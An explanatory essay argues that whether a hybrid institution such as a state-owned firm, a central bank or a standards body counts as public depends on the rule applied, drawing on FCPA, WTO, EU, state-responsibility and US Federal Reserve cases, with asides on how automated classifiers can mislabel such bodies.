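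Lincoln (2025), a law student's note on *Esquenazi*, describes the test as the federal government's go-to rule but finds it still unclear which attributes make a body an instrumentality. Few new court decisions are likely to clarify this soon. President Trump paused most enforcement of the Act in February 2025, and enforcement was still slow in the second quarter of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026). The Act still applies, however, and in February 2026 a Pennsylvania jury convicted a former coal executive over bribes for contracts with a state-run company abroad, according to Mondaq's *The FCPA Still at Work* (2026).

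Statisticians also use control to decide which companies belong to the public sector in national accounts. Under Statistics Finland's *Classification of Sectors 2023* (2023), government control may be established by a single factor or by several weaker ones together.

### Governmental authority: the "public body" dispute

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit subsidies that come from a government or "any public body". Suppose a Chinese state-owned mill sells cheap steel to a pipe maker. If the mill is a public body, the cheap steel may be a subsidy, and the United States may charge a countervailing duty, an extra tariff that offsets it. If the mill is not a public body, the low price is normally not a subsidy unless the government told the mill to charge it.

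Investigators traditionally used two steps to decide whether a state-owned firm was a public body, according to Regulating for Globalization's *The Way the AB Has Approached WTO Case Law Is Not Helping* (2019). They checked whether the government owned a majority of the firm, and then whether this gave it effective control. China challenged the American use of this approach. A WTO panel sided with the United States and held that a public body is any entity that a government controls. In March 2011 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, reversed the panel. It held that a public body must be one that "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority" (quoted in IELP Blog's *The Appellate Body and the Meaning of "Public Body"*, 2011). Majority ownership could still be evidence of such authority, but it was not enough on its own.

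China won only in part under the new test. In the same decision, the Appellate Body rejected the American findings that majority state-owned suppliers of steel and other inputs were public bodies, because those findings rested mainly on ownership. But it upheld the finding that China's majority state-owned commercial banks were public bodies, because there was also evidence that they lent in line with government industrial policy.

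Critics think the test is wrong to require governmental authority. Regulating for Globalization points out that the WTO's definition of a subsidy includes selling goods, and that a public body that sells goods must be a commercial enterprise. Such enterprises seldom hold anything like governmental authority. A test based on control would also stop a government from routing subsidies through a company it owns. The case for the Appellate Body's reading is that "public body" stands next to "government" in the agreement, and that a state can own a firm without using it to govern. The practical effect of the change is uncertain. *What Is a 'Public Body' for the Purpose of Determining a Subsidy*, an article in a trade-law journal, found the new standard less certain than the old but left open whether it had narrowed the rules.

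A second case between the two countries, which began in 2012, shows that a party can win the argument over which test applies and still lose when it is applied. The US Department of Commerce redid its findings with more evidence about the role of state enterprises in China's economy. China argued that a firm's governmental authority also had to be connected to the particular sale. In July 2019 the Appellate Body disagreed, and the American findings stood. The majority said the inquiry focuses on the firm's "core characteristics, and its relationship with government", in a passage that Third World Network reproduces. IELP Blog's *Separate Opinion in Today's Appellate Body Report* (2019) reports that one judge accepted the result but wrote separately that the majority had repeated an "unclear and inaccurate" statement of the test.

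The case continued over other issues. In January 2022 an arbitrator allowed China to retaliate against $645 million of American trade a year, according to WITA, a trade association in Washington. China had asked for $2.4 billion and the United States had proposed $120 million. Because the award concerned those other issues, it is not evidence that China won on public bodies. The Appellate Body has been unable to clarify its test since December 2019, when it lost its quorum.

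### Public service and special powers: EU law

An EU directive requires member states to pass legislation by a deadline. If a state fails to do so, people can often rely on the directive in court against the state, because the state should not benefit from its own failure. They cannot rely on it against a private company, so courts have to decide which companies count as an "emanation of the state".

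In *Foster v British Gas* (1990), women relied on a directive on equal treatment to challenge British Gas for making them retire at 60 when men could work until 65. At the time of the retirements, British Gas was a nationalized corporation with a legal monopoly on supplying gas, and the government could give it directions. The European Court of Justice ruled that a directive binds a body of any legal form if the state has made it responsible for a public service under state control and it has special powers for that purpose beyond those of ordinary companies. But elsewhere in the judgment, the court referred to bodies under state authority or control *or* with special powers. For 27 years it was unclear whether a body had to meet every condition.

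In *Farrell v Whitty* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a body does not have to meet all the conditions in *Foster* for someone to rely on a directive against it. Elaine Farrell was in a van crash in Ireland while riding in the back, which had no seats. The driver was uninsured. The Motor Insurers' Bureau of Ireland, a private company that insurers fund to compensate victims of uninsured drivers, refused to pay because Irish law did not require cover for people in that part of a vehicle, although an EU directive did. The Court held that Farrell could rely on the directive against the Bureau, even though the state owned no shares in it and did not run it. The state had given the Bureau a task in the public interest, and Irish law gave it special powers by requiring every motor insurer to join and fund it.

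### Acts instead of institutions: state responsibility

When one country accuses another of breaking international law through a company, the standard rules are the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of existing law. Unlike the tests above, the articles other than Article 4 determine whether a particular act counts as an act of the state, rather than giving the institution a permanent classification.

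Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries and courts, and any other body that has this status under the country's own law. Everything an organ does in that capacity is an act of the state. Article 5 covers bodies that are not organs but that the law empowers to exercise some governmental authority. The Commission's commentary gives the example of an airline with delegated immigration powers. The state is responsible when the airline turns away a passenger at the border, but not when it sells a ticket. Article 8 covers anyone who acts on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the act in question. The state must have used its influence to bring about that act, so owning a company is not enough.

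The Appellate Body considered its definition of a public body consistent with Article 5. But once a firm is a public body under WTO rules, all its relevant conduct counts as the state's, while Article 5 requires a check of each act.

### One invented firm under every test

A hypothetical electricity grid company is a separate corporation that pays its own debts. The state directly owns 48 percent of the shares and can veto major decisions, while thousands of small investors own the rest. The law forbids anyone else to run a grid. The table places the company wherever each rule applies, so the shareholding state is a US state in the first row, a foreign country under the other American rules, and an EU member state in the row on directives.

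| Rule | What decides | Result for the grid company | Fact that could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity of a US state | Separate corporation, liable for its own judgments | Not an arm of the state | A law that makes the state pay its judgments |
| Foreign sovereign immunity, by shares | State itself owns a majority | Not an instrumentality | A further 3 percent of the shares |
| Foreign sovereign immunity, as an organ | National purpose, supervision, public staff, exclusive rights, local law | Open; the monopoly helps | Who founded it, and who employs the staff |
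| US foreign bribery law | Government control, and a function the government treats as its own | Uncertain, leaning toward instrumentality | Who appoints the managers |
| WTO subsidy rules | Governmental authority | Probably not a public body | Evidence that it carries out state policy |
| EU directives | State control, or a public task with special powers | Probably an emanation of the state | A ruling that its monopoly is not a special power |
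| State responsibility | Governmental power or state instructions behind the act | Varies from act to act | The act in question |
| National accounts | Government control | Probably public | How much the veto covers |

The results differ because each rule has a different purpose, so deciding whether the grid company is "really" public would not settle any of the rows. Immunity for American states protects their treasuries and their dignity, and a company that pays its own judgments does not threaten the treasury. The bribery law is meant to keep officials honest, and a manager of a monopoly can take bribes whether the state owns 48 or 52 percent of it. The EU rule stops a state from gaining by its own failure to legislate, so it applies to bodies that do the state's work.

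The result under bribery law is the hardest to predict. The grid company resembles the Malaysian telecommunications company, with a slightly larger state holding and a similar veto, and its legal monopoly is further evidence that it performs a government function. But Malaysia's government had also filled most of the senior posts with political appointees, and we don't know who appoints the grid company's managers. If private shareholders do, the general advice about minority holdings becomes more persuasive. A model should therefore find out who appoints the managers before it searches for more case law.

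A single change in the facts can affect some of these tests and not others. If the state buys another 3 percent of the shares, the company becomes an instrumentality for foreign sovereign immunity and the case under bribery law gets stronger, but nothing changes under *Galette*. If the state instead accepts legal liability for the company's judgments, the conclusion in the first row becomes doubtful, but the share count stays the same. Ending the monopoly would weaken the case under EU law and bribery law, but not the case for putting the company in the public sector of the national accounts.

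The tests for state responsibility apply to each act, not to the company as a whole. If the law lets the company seize land for pylons, taking a farmer's field is an act of the state under Article 5, but buying office chairs is not. If a minister orders the company to cut off an embassy's electricity, the state is responsible under Article 8, even though the company has no governmental power to do so. A database column for "state-owned" therefore cannot record whether the state is responsible for a particular act.

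### Researchers use different definitions too

Economists do not have to satisfy a court, but they have not agreed on one definition of a state-owned firm, even for a single country. Wang (2025), in *Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change*, explains that some studies of Chinese companies classify firms by their registered ownership type and others by who holds the shares. Wang uses shares and counts a manufacturer as state-owned in any year when the state provides at least 50 percent of its paid-in capital. Manso (2026), in *Volatility Spillovers in China's Real Estate Crisis*, counts a property developer as state-owned if the state is its largest shareholder, whatever the percentage.

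The grid company is state-owned by Manso's definition, since no other shareholder comes close to the state's 48 percent. By Wang's definition, it is private if the remaining capital is all private and domestic. If foreign investors hold enough of that capital that no group reaches half, the company is "mixed". This category makes up less than 1 percent of Wang's observations, and the study does not analyze it separately. Under a registration-based definition, one would have to check how the company is registered.

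Wang's data also show that a firm's classification under an ownership threshold can change repeatedly. Of the 35,663 firms that were state-owned in at least one year between 1998 and 2008, 3,613 (about a tenth) crossed the 50 percent line more than once. Wang dropped these "flicker" firms from the study, which is reasonable when measuring the effects of privatization, because that requires a clear before and after. An AI system asked to classify one of these firms cannot leave it out, and should expect that a label from one year may be wrong in another.

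Some studies found that privatizing Chinese state firms raised productivity, and others found little effect on growth. Wang traces much of that disagreement to which firms the studies sampled. The legal definitions matter more directly when someone merges two datasets that both have a column called "state-owned". Manso warns more broadly that treating China's private firms as independent of the state is "essentially a false dichotomy", because large firms of both kinds depend on official support.

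### Intel as a boundary case

Intel is further from the thresholds than the grid company, but the definitions still give different results for it. The US government is its largest shareholder, with a passive 9.9 percent stake. The 2025 deal also gave the government a warrant to buy roughly another 5 percent, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. Using the warrant would bring the government's stake to about 15 percent, far short of a majority.

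Most of the tests would classify Intel as private. It is an ordinary corporation, founded privately, and it pays its own debts. American bribery and foreign-immunity law do not apply to the US government's own holdings. But other countries have bribery laws based on the same international convention, and a prosecutor abroad might have to decide whether an Intel manager is an American public official. The convention's commentary covers enterprises over which a government exercises "a dominant influence". The US government does not seem to have that influence over Intel, because it is a passive minority shareholder and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

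Article 8 could give a different result for a particular act. According to board papers that Primack reported, Intel's directors felt they had little choice about the deal. If officials used similar pressure to make Intel refuse a foreign customer, a court might attribute the refusal to the United States, provided there was evidence that the officials had directed it. Intel would otherwise remain a private company.

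If Manso's definition were applied outside China, a company whose largest shareholder is the state would be state-owned. Intel would therefore qualify, even though other investors hold more than 90 percent of its shares. It would stop qualifying as soon as another investor built up a slightly larger stake than the government's, even if the government had not bought or sold any shares.

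## Public under one rule and private under another

The invented grid company is probably an emanation of the state under EU law and probably not a public body under WTO rules, although its shareholders, managers and monopoly are the same in both cases. One explanation, the thesis of purpose-relative status, is that an institution has a status only under a particular rule. The thesis follows from four premises. First, a rule attaches a consequence to status, such as a duty to release documents. Second, legislators, or the courts that apply the rule, choose the criteria for that status. Third, they choose criteria that suit the rule's aim, so the criteria differ between rules. Fourth, some institutions meet one set of criteria but fail another. Describing those institutions as "public" is incomplete unless the rule is named, much as "of legal age" is incomplete for a nineteen-year-old American,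 who is old enough to vote but not to buy alcohol.

Whether an institution counts as public or private can depend on the rule and the date. A finance ministry is public under every rule, so people can call it public without naming one, but for a hybrid they need to state the rule. Some facts, such as whose name is on the share register, do not depend on the rule. A given rule may also have exactly one right answer for a given company, and a court can get that answer wrong.

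If an institution can be public under one rule and private under another, judges should reach opposite results by applying different criteria, without seeing a contradiction. A rival view holds that every institution has one true status and that the law occasionally treats it as having another for convenience. On that view, judges should present any departure from the true status as an exception. Central banks are a good test because courts have had to classify them under so many rules.

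### The Reserve Banks: torts, taxes and bribes

In 1979 a vehicle belonging to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco injured a man named John Lewis. He sued the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the government liable for the negligence of federal employees. The Act covers corporations that act primarily as instrumentalities of the United States, so the case depended on whether a Reserve Bank is one.

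The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against Lewis in *Lewis v. United States* (1982). The court mainly considered whether the government controls a body's day-to-day operations. The federal government regulates the Reserve Banks, but each Bank's own directors supervise its work, and commercial banks elect most of those directors. Congress appropriates no money for the Banks, and they buy their own liability insurance. The judges concluded that, for the purposes of the Federal Tort Claims Act, the Reserve Banks are "independent, privately owned and locally controlled corporations". Crash victims can still sue a Reserve Bank in its own name.

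In the same opinion the judges accepted that Reserve Banks are federal instrumentalities when a state tries to tax them. The tax test is much broader and covers any body that performs an important governmental function. Congress has also exempted the Banks from all taxes except those on real estate. The same court held that year, in *United States v. Hollingshead*, that a Reserve Bank employee who recommended how to spend federal funds was a "public official" under the federal bribery statute.

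Each result fits the aim of its rule. It makes sense for the United States to pay for accidents that its officials might have prevented through closer supervision, but federal officials do not supervise a Reserve Bank's drivers. A state tax can hamper federal work no matter who carries it out. The judges did not present either result as an exception to what the Banks really are, which supports the thesis over its rival.

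An institution's status can differ even between phrases of a single statute, as a later case about the Reserve Banks shows. Two whistleblowers alleged that Wells Fargo and banks it had taken over had lied about their finances to borrow cheaply from the Reserve Banks. The False Claims Act penalizes false requests for money made to an officer, employee or agent of the United States. In *United States ex rel. Kraus v. Wells Fargo* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York held that Reserve Bank staff are not officers or employees of the United States, but that the Banks act as its agents when they make such loans. The suit could therefore proceed.

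People who believe that the Federal Reserve is a private company often quote the description from *Lewis*, usually without the words that limit it to the Tort Claims Act. A language model trained on many copies of the shortened version may repeat it as a general truth. Even the full sentence covers only the twelve Reserve Banks, not the Board of Governors, whose seven members the President appoints with the Senate's consent.

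### Dismissing a Governor

The Federal Reserve Board's status became urgent in 2025, when President Trump began dismissing members of independent agencies whom Congress had protected from removal without cause. Two of them, from the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board, argued that if the President could remove them, he could remove the Federal Reserve's Governors too. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the comparison in *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), a short order that let both dismissals stand while the lawsuits continued. It called the Federal Reserve "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816.

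The order's only support for this sentence was a footnote from an earlier case. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed out that in the footnote the Court had assumed for the sake of argument that the Federal Reserve might have a special historical status. In her view, the Federal Reserve's independence rested on the same foundations as that of the other agencies.

"Quasi-private" also describes the whole Federal Reserve System, whereas the dispute was about the Governors. Nobody owns the Board, so an AI system that recorded the Board's status as "quasi-private" would have labeled the wrong body.

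The Supreme Court settled the general issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the June 29, 2026 ruling that weakened the Institute of Peace's case. It voted 6 to 3 to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from being removed without cause. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the President must be able to remove subordinates who exercise executive power. The Commission exercises that power when it makes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them.

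Roberts added that a body does not have executive power just because Congress created it. He gave the examples of the Boy Scouts of America and Georgetown University, which have charters from Congress but no executive power. He also left aside the Federal Reserve, which he said may be an example of functions that the country has traditionally kept outside the executive branch. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the rest of the opinion but not this part.

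The exception became law the same day, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a 5–4 decision also written by Roberts. In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Governor, over allegations that before she joined the Board she had named two homes at once as her main residence to get better mortgage terms. The law allows the removal of a Governor only "for cause". The Court kept Cook in office while her lawsuit continued. Its immediate, narrow ground was that the President had given her no proper notice of the charges and no chance to answer them, and a social media post demanding that she resign did not count. The justices did not decide whether the allegations were true or serious enough to justify removal, and the President remained free to try again with a fair procedure.

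The majority also held that the protection for Governors is constitutional, although the government had not disputed this. Roberts relied on the history of the First and Second Banks. Private stockholders chose the First Bank's directors, even though the government owned part of it, and the President appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed the First Bank, wanted it under "a *private* not a *public* Direction" because even the suspicion of political manipulation would damage its credit. Roberts read this history as evidence that the founding generation wanted to keep monetary policy free of political interference, and he placed the Federal Reserve in that tradition.

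Thomas replied that the majority "endorses a contradiction". He argued that if the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, the Board cannot exercise some of it independently. Yet the Board does exercise executive power, since it can fine banks a million dollars a day for breaking its reporting rules, ban individuals from banking and regulate debit card fees. The First and Second Banks had no sovereign power and did not officially set monetary policy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the protection and *Slaughter* and asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it, but she did not say that the protection was unconstitutional. She thought the Court should not have reached the issue in this case. Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch dissented on other grounds and expressed no view on that issue.

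The other side also alleged inconsistency. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority in *Cook*, but her dissent in *Slaughter* objected to "ad hoc historical exceptions". She questioned why only monetary policy should be protected from politics if the founders knew that some government work needs that protection. She also asked how closely a modern agency must resemble its historical model. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh joined both majority opinions.

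Roberts answered that a tradition can change, and that the Federal Reserve could be more powerful than its predecessors in a more complex economy. He also cited historians who describe the early banks as a check on state banks, which partly answers Thomas's point about regulation. This defense is stronger for setting interest rates than for supervising banks or banning bankers. The comparison is also weakest for the Board of Governors, the part of the Federal Reserve at issue. Private stockholders chose most of the early banks' directors, and member banks still choose most of a Reserve Bank's directors, but the President appoints every Governor.

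Purpose-relative status explains how a Reserve Bank can be private in a tort case and federal in a tax case, because those cases involve different rules. It cannot resolve this dispute, because *Slaughter* and *Cook* both apply the same rule, on the President's power to remove officers. The results are consistent only if the rule itself exempts agencies with a suitable precursor from the founding period. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court may look for such precursors in future cases, and describes *Cook* as the only exception so far. The rival view has some support here, because the majority did treat the Federal Reserve as a special case.

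The exception may also have a limit. In a footnote to *Cook*, Roberts wrote that the ruling covers the Federal Reserve with its existing enforcement powers and does not suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers only remotely connected with monetary policy. If Congress added such powers, a model could not assume that *Cook* still settled the Governors' position.

### Iran's central bank and Switzerland's

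Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi, held about $1.75 billion in bonds in a New York account. American courts had awarded damages against Iran to victims of terrorist attacks and their families, and in 2012 Congress made the bonds available to pay those damages. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. It relied on a 1955 treaty in which each country had promised to protect the other's "companies", so it had to argue that its central bank was a company. In the American courts, the bank had claimed the immunity that US law gives to the property of foreign central banks.

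The treaty defined "companies" broadly enough to include state-owned ones. In a preliminary ruling in 2019, the Court held that whether an institution counts as a company depends on the nature of its activities. A body that performs only sovereign functions is not a company, but one that also does commercial business can be a company to that extent, even if the business is a sideline. Iran argued that its central bank had bought bonds as any investor does. In March 2023 the Court rejected this argument by 10 votes to 5, finding that the purchases were inseparable from the bank's sovereign function as a central bank. The bank was therefore not a company under the treaty, so the Court had no jurisdiction over the claims about its bonds. Iran won some of its claims concerning other Iranian companies.

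The judges could have classified the purchases by the transaction alone, ignoring its purpose, as American immunity law does. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Argentina and its central bank had acted commercially when they issued bonds to manage a currency crisis, because private parties issue bonds too. A central bank's bond dealings can therefore be sovereign under a treaty about companies and commercial under an immunity statute.

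Bank Markazi had two possible statuses, but this did not guarantee that either would protect it. It was too governmental to count as a company, and the Court had also held in 2019 that the treaty did not protect sovereign immunity. An AI system should therefore check each rule separately, and not infer that an institution excluded from a rule for private bodies must benefit from the matching rule for public ones.

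The Swiss National Bank looks more private than Bank Markazi. It is a company limited by shares, and its 100,000 shares trade on the Swiss stock exchange. Ordinary Swiss company law applies unless the statute on the bank provides otherwise. The federal government owns none of the shares. The cantons (the country's states) and the banks they own hold roughly half, and other investors hold the rest.

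The shareholders have little power over policy, though. The constitution requires the bank to conduct monetary policy in the interests of the country as a whole. The federal government appoints six of the eleven members of the council that oversees the bank, as well as the board that sets interest rates. The statute caps the dividend at 6 percent of the shares' face value, or 15 francs a share, and any further profit the bank distributes goes to the federal government and the cantons.

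A stock exchange is right to treat the Swiss National Bank as a listed company, because investors need its accounts and notice of its shareholders' meeting. Someone who wants to know who is responsible for Swiss interest rates should treat it as a public body. Under the American rule on foreign sovereign immunity, it would probably fail the majority-ownership test, because shares held by the cantons' banks would not count as the cantons' own after *Dole*, and without them the cantons hold less than half. To get immunity, it would have to qualify as an organ of the state instead.

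### What Congress can disclaim

Congress has declared several hybrids to be private, including the rifle-practice corporation, and people have long debated whether such declarations work. The U.S. Supreme Court gave a partial answer in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a case about Amtrak. Michael Lebron, an artist, had arranged to display a work attacking the Coors brewing family's support for right-wing causes on a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station. Amtrak rejected the work because it was political. Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which restricts government but not private companies. Amtrak cited its founding statute, in which Congress had declared that Amtrak would not be an agency or establishment of the US government.

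By 8 votes to 1, the justices held that this disclaimer settles Amtrak's status for matters within Congress's control. Congress can therefore exempt Amtrak from the statutes on government procurement or administrative procedure, and can deny it the government's immunity from lawsuits. But Congress cannot release a body from the Constitution by calling it private. The justices held that Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes because of its origin, its purpose and who appoints its board. The appeals court in Washington later used the same test for the United States Institute of Peace.

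Lebron still lost when the case went back to the appeals court in New York, which held that Amtrak could keep political advertising off that billboard without violating the First Amendment. Classifying Amtrak as governmental made the Amendment apply, but the judges still had to decide what it required.

The reasoning in *Lebron* suggests a general principle that a declaration of legal status binds only under rules that its author has the power to change. Congress can decide what its own statutes mean by "agency", but not what the Constitution means by "government". This helps explain why New Jersey could not make its bus company an arm of the state under the US Constitution just by calling it an instrumentality. When an AI system finds a sentence such as "the corporation is not an agency of the United States", it should check who wrote the sentence and who controls the rule being applied.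 If Congress wrote the sentence and the rule is a federal statute, the sentence is strong evidence and may be conclusive. Under a constitutional rule or another country's law, it is one fact to weigh among several.

### One word for many rules

Legal theorists had worked out much of the reasoning behind purpose-relative status before any of these cases. In *Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach* (1935), the American lawyer and philosopher Felix Cohen attacked the idea that legal categories name things in the world. His opening example was a Pennsylvania coal company that someone wanted to sue in New York. The judges asked whether the company was present in New York, as though a corporation had a location one could observe. Cohen compared this to asking how many angels can stand on the point of a needle. He thought the judges should have asked practical questions, such as how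 hard it would be for customers to sue elsewhere and how much a trial in New York would burden the company. The word "present" could only state the conclusion they drew from the answers.

The question "Is the Federal Reserve really private?" resembles the one about the coal company. A judge in a tort case has to decide whether the United States should pay for a Reserve Bank's accidents. If the judge reasons that the United States need not pay because the Bank is private, the judge has assumed the conclusion. Cohen's remedy was to ask what follows from the classification and whether that result serves the rule's purpose.

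The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross explained why lawyers keep such words anyway. His essay *Tû-Tû*, which appeared in English in 1957, describes an imaginary island people who believe that anyone who eats the chief's food becomes *tû-tû*, and that anyone who is *tû-tû* must undergo a purification ceremony. The word refers to nothing, but together the two beliefs produce an intelligible rule that anyone who eats the chief's food must undergo the ceremony. Ross argued that "ownership" works the same way, linking facts such as buying or inheriting a house to consequences such as the right to evict a trespasser.

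The word "ownership" reduces the number of rules a lawyer needs. Suppose any of five facts can make someone an owner and ownership has four consequences. Without the word, a lawyer would need twenty rules to connect every fact to every consequence. With it, nine are enough, because five rules lead from the facts to ownership and four lead from ownership to the consequences. In general, *p* facts and *n* consequences need *p* × *n* rules without the word and *p* + *n* with it.

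A legal label such as "owner" is a useful shortcut only if every fact that makes someone an owner brings all the consequences of ownership. Labels for hybrid institutions can fail this condition, as "federal instrumentality" does for a Reserve Bank. Performing an important governmental function makes the Bank immune from state taxes, but it does not make the United States liable for the Bank's accidents, because liability depends on day-to-day control. Reasoning from the function to the label and then to liability therefore gives the wrong answer, even though each step looks sound. A language model can easily make this mistake if it has learned "Reserve Banks are federal instrumentalities" from a tax case and then reads the same words in the Tort Claims Act.

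Cohen sometimes wrote as if law were only a prediction of what judges will do, which is of little use to a judge who has to decide a case. Ross's claim that "ownership" refers to nothing is stronger than his argument requires, since the word's meaning could instead consist in the inferences it allows. Purpose-relative status needs only the claim that a legal category gets its content from the facts and consequences that a rule connects, not the more extreme version of either theory.

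### The case for a single label

Many people who classify institutions cannot answer "it depends on the rule". Statisticians have to put each body in one sector of the economy, because a body in two sectors would be counted twice in the totals. A register may have room for only one entry per institution. In conversation, someone who calls Amtrak public usually has no rule in mind. The objection is that requiring a legal citation for every label would make it impossible to compile tables or talk normally about institutions.

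Statisticians need a single label for each institution, and their manuals set criteria that fit the purpose of the accounts. The US national accounts include the Reserve Banks' earnings in corporate profits. They also record the money the Banks send to the Treasury as a tax on corporate income, although Congress has exempted the Banks from federal income tax. Both entries suit accounts meant to track flows of money between sectors, but neither proves that the Reserve Banks are taxable companies. A heading such as "sector in the national accounts" helps prevent that misreading and takes up little space.

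Ordinary speech is a harder case because no manual defines its terms. Someone who calls the Federal Reserve a public institution is probably summing up its form, ownership, control and function. Such a summary also has a purpose, which is to give a stranger a rough idea of the institution, and a listener who needs more can ask. The summary can be fair, but it doesn't settle legal questions, such as whether the Reserve Banks must release their records or whether a particular gift is legal.

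Keeping a separate status column for each rule becomes impractical when a database has to serve hundreds of rules. It is better to record the facts the rules depend on, such as who appoints the directors, who supervises daily work and who pays the debts, and to work out the status under a particular rule when someone asks. For example, an entry showing that a Reserve Bank manages its own staff and helps carry out the country's monetary policy supports both the tort ruling and the tax ruling, whereas the label "private" supports only the tort ruling.

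## Private organizations whose standards have legal force

A standards organization can be private in form, ownership and control and still write a text that people must legally obey. An AI system therefore has to classify the organization and its text separately. This differs from the case of a central bank, which is hard to classify because the bank itself is partly governmental.

### From committee draft to legal duty

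A private standard gains legal force in three steps. First, a private body drafts it. At ASTM International, an American nonprofit, committees of manufacturers, users and other specialists agree on matters such as how to test steel. At this stage, following the standard is voluntary.

Second, a law refers to the standard, usually by title and edition, without reprinting it. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. A law may also do this indirectly, by adopting another private body's code that cites the standard. For example, the International Code Council, another American nonprofit, cites ASTM standards in its model building code, which has no legal force until a state or city enacts it.

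Third, the law gives the reference an effect. It may require compliance with the standard, so that a builder who departs from it breaks the law. Or it may create a presumption that a product meeting the standard also meets the law's general requirements. In that case, a manufacturer who uses another method can still try to prove that the product complies.

Most laws that cite a private standard refer to one edition, and later revisions have no legal force until a legislature or agency adopts them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), a summary of a lawsuit over ten ASTM standards, notes that ASTM had updated nine of them since the 2018 building code cited them. An assistant that looked up the current editions of those nine would have found different text from that in the code. Some laws instead refer to a standard "as amended", which lets the private body change the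 law by revising the standard, without a government vote.

A public body can also publish standards that almost nobody is legally required to follow. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is a federal agency, but private companies are generally free to ignore its Cybersecurity Framework.

### Three European rulings

EU product law relies heavily on presumptions. A directive sets general requirements, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks a private body such as the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) to write a "harmonised standard" that supplies the technical detail. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that meet the standard are presumed to meet the directive's requirements that it covers.

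The first of the three rulings, *Fra.bo* (2012), was about the conduct of DVGW, a private German association for the gas and water industry that writes standards for products such as pipe fittings and certifies them. DVGW rejected a test report on copper water-pipe fittings made by Fra.bo, an Italian company, because it had not approved the Italian firm that wrote the report. Fra.bo argued that the rejection breached the EU rule on the free movement of goods, which restrains governments from obstructing imports.

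DVGW is a private nonprofit. Germany did not fund it, and public bodies had no decisive influence over its standards or certificates. European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012) gives three reasons why the Court of Justice nevertheless applied Article 34 to it. German law treated products with a DVGW certificate as compliant. The only alternative, an independent expert's report, was of little or no practical use because of administrative difficulties and extra costs. And almost all German customers bought certified fittings. DVGW therefore had the power, in practice, to decide which fittings could enter the German market.

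The Court held only that the free-movement rule covered DVGW's standard-setting and certification. It did not call DVGW a public body or its standard a law. Two of the Court's three reasons are matters of degree, and European Law Blog asks whether the result would have been different if some customers had ignored the certificates or if the expert's report had been easier to get. An AI system should therefore not assume that the rule covers every private certifier.

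*James Elliott Construction* (2016) was about the standard itself. Irish Asphalt supplied crushed stone for the floors of a youth center in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, and cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable. The builder, James Elliott Construction, spent €1.5 million on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt. An Irish court found that the stone did not meet the Irish version of a CEN standard, particularly on sulfur. Ireland's Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice, whose job is to interpret EU law, whether it could interpret the standard.

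The Court of Justice of the European Union (2016) answered that it could, because a harmonised standard of this kind "forms part of EU law". It acknowledged that CEN is a private organization, but the Commission had started, managed and monitored the work, and the standard had legal effects only because the Commission published the reference to it. Products that met the standard could circulate throughout the EU, and member states could not impose extra requirements on them.

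The same judgment limited the standard's legal effect. The directive was meant to remove barriers to trade and did not harmonize contract law. The standard therefore did not determine how or when the builder had to prove that the stone was defective, and an Irish court would not have had to presume that stone meeting the standard was of merchantable quality. The standard was EU law on market access, but it did not bind the Irish court in the contract dispute. A text's legal status, like an institution's, can depend on the purpose for which it is classified.

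Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling reached. In *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017) wrote that only three years earlier people had taken it as self-evident that standards were voluntary and non-binding. The *Legal Opinion on the European System of Harmonised Standards* took a narrower view, that the phrase "part of EU law" concerned only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts.

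The third ruling, in March 2024, made the narrower view hard to defend. Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that puts laws and standards online, and the Irish group Right to Know had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect commercial interests, including copyright. The Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because these standards are part of EU law and people need free access to the law that governs them. In *Is It Really All About the Money*, Kanevskaia calls the decision a landmark.

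But the duty to disclose fell on the Commission, under a regulation about documents that EU institutions hold, so the ruling did not turn CEN into a public body. The Court also did not decide whether the standards were still under copyright. If a user asks whether CEN must provide its standards for free, it is wrong to answer "yes, because they are EU law", but the ruling does give the user a reason to ask the Commission for them.

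### Copyright in the United States

American courts reached a similar practical result through copyright law. Nobody can own the copyright in a statute or a judicial opinion. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that this is because judges and legislators cannot be the "authors", in the copyright sense, of what they write in their official roles. Standards organizations are not legislators, so they can use this reasoning to argue that they keep their copyright even after a law refers to their work.

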